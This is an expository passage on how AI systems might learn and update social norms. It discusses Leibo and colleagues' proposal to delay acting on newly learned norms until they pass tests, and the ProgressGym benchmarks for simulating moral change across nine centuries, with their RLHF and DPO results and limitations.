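Leibo and colleagues propose that models keep learning norms but not act on them straight away. A model would learn norms from the approval and disapproval people express towards it or towards each other. The signals could include rebukes, "dislike" buttons and records of why moderators banned someone from a forum. A newly learned norm would stay inactive until it had passed stress tests and safety checks.

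They imagine many communities doing this with their own versions of a shared base model. Each version would then learn its norms from the users who had to live with them, and a comedy forum wouldn't set the rules for a school. The base model's developer would remain responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal limits, which no community could vote to remove.

The proposal doesn't specify what the tests should contain. For an ordinary norm, one test could check whether the signal comes from many unconnected people, since a coordinated group like the one that targeted Tay would fail it. Another could check whether the signal lasts. If disapproval of a practice surged after a scandal and faded within two years, a system that waited two years would not mistake the surge for a lasting change. A third test could compare the new norm with survey results, if any exist.

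Such tests can detect manipulation and passing fashions, but not moral decline. A cruel norm that millions of people sincerely hold for decades would pass all three. Someone has to judge the norm itself, and people who disagree about the norm will also disagree about who should judge it.

Waiting also increases the user's lag, and the DeepMind model can be used to estimate by how much. At the default settings, if an assistant that learns from its user waits a further ten steps before acting on what it has learned, the user's lag grows from 40 steps to 60. If the assistant learns directly from society, the same delay raises the lag from 13.3 steps to 20, exactly what it would be without an assistant.

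Developers could avoid much of this downside by delaying only the change in behaviour. An assistant could tell an employee today that most companies in their industry now accept home working, and how strong the evidence is, while developers kept its default email tone unchanged until the tests were finished. The employee could still ask for a different tone.

### Simulating moral change over nine centuries

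Qiu and colleagues argue in *ProgressGym* that following norms, even carefully, tends to reinforce whatever people think now. They propose that AI systems should learn how moral views develop and try to anticipate where they are heading. They point to the abolition of slavery as the kind of progress that locking in the views of the time could have prevented.

The historical models that simulate the people of each century have 8 billion or 70 billion weights and were trained on 38 gigabytes of books, laws and other documents. Besides PG-Follow, which tests whether an AI system keeps up with changing values, the project has two harder tests. In PG-Predict, the system learns from the values of past and present centuries and is scored on how close it comes to the values of later ones. PG-Coevolve simulates the feedback loop, in which the AI learns from the simulated people and they learn from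 its output, before history moves on by a century. The score measures how close the simulated people's values come to those that actually followed.

The researchers compared systems that followed the latest values with systems that extended past trends. They trained both kinds with RLHF and DPO, two standard methods for training a model on human preferences. The table gives the best score for each combination, using the more successful of two ways to extend a trend. Higher scores are better.

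| Test | Training method | Following | Extending the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Predict | RLHF | 23.3 | 29.5 |
| PG-Predict | DPO | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| PG-Coevolve | RLHF | 38.6 | Training failed |
| PG-Coevolve | DPO | 36.7 | 39.0 |

Neither approach consistently performed better, and the best prediction of future values came from a system that was not designed to predict them. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory. They concede that their historical models reflect real trends in values only to a limited extent, and that the texts, almost all in English, contain little cultural diversity.

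The scoring also treats later values as morally better. The researchers say they make no assumption about the direction of progress, but both tests reward closeness to the values of later centuries. If people had become crueller between two centuries, an AI system that sped up that change would have scored higher for progress.
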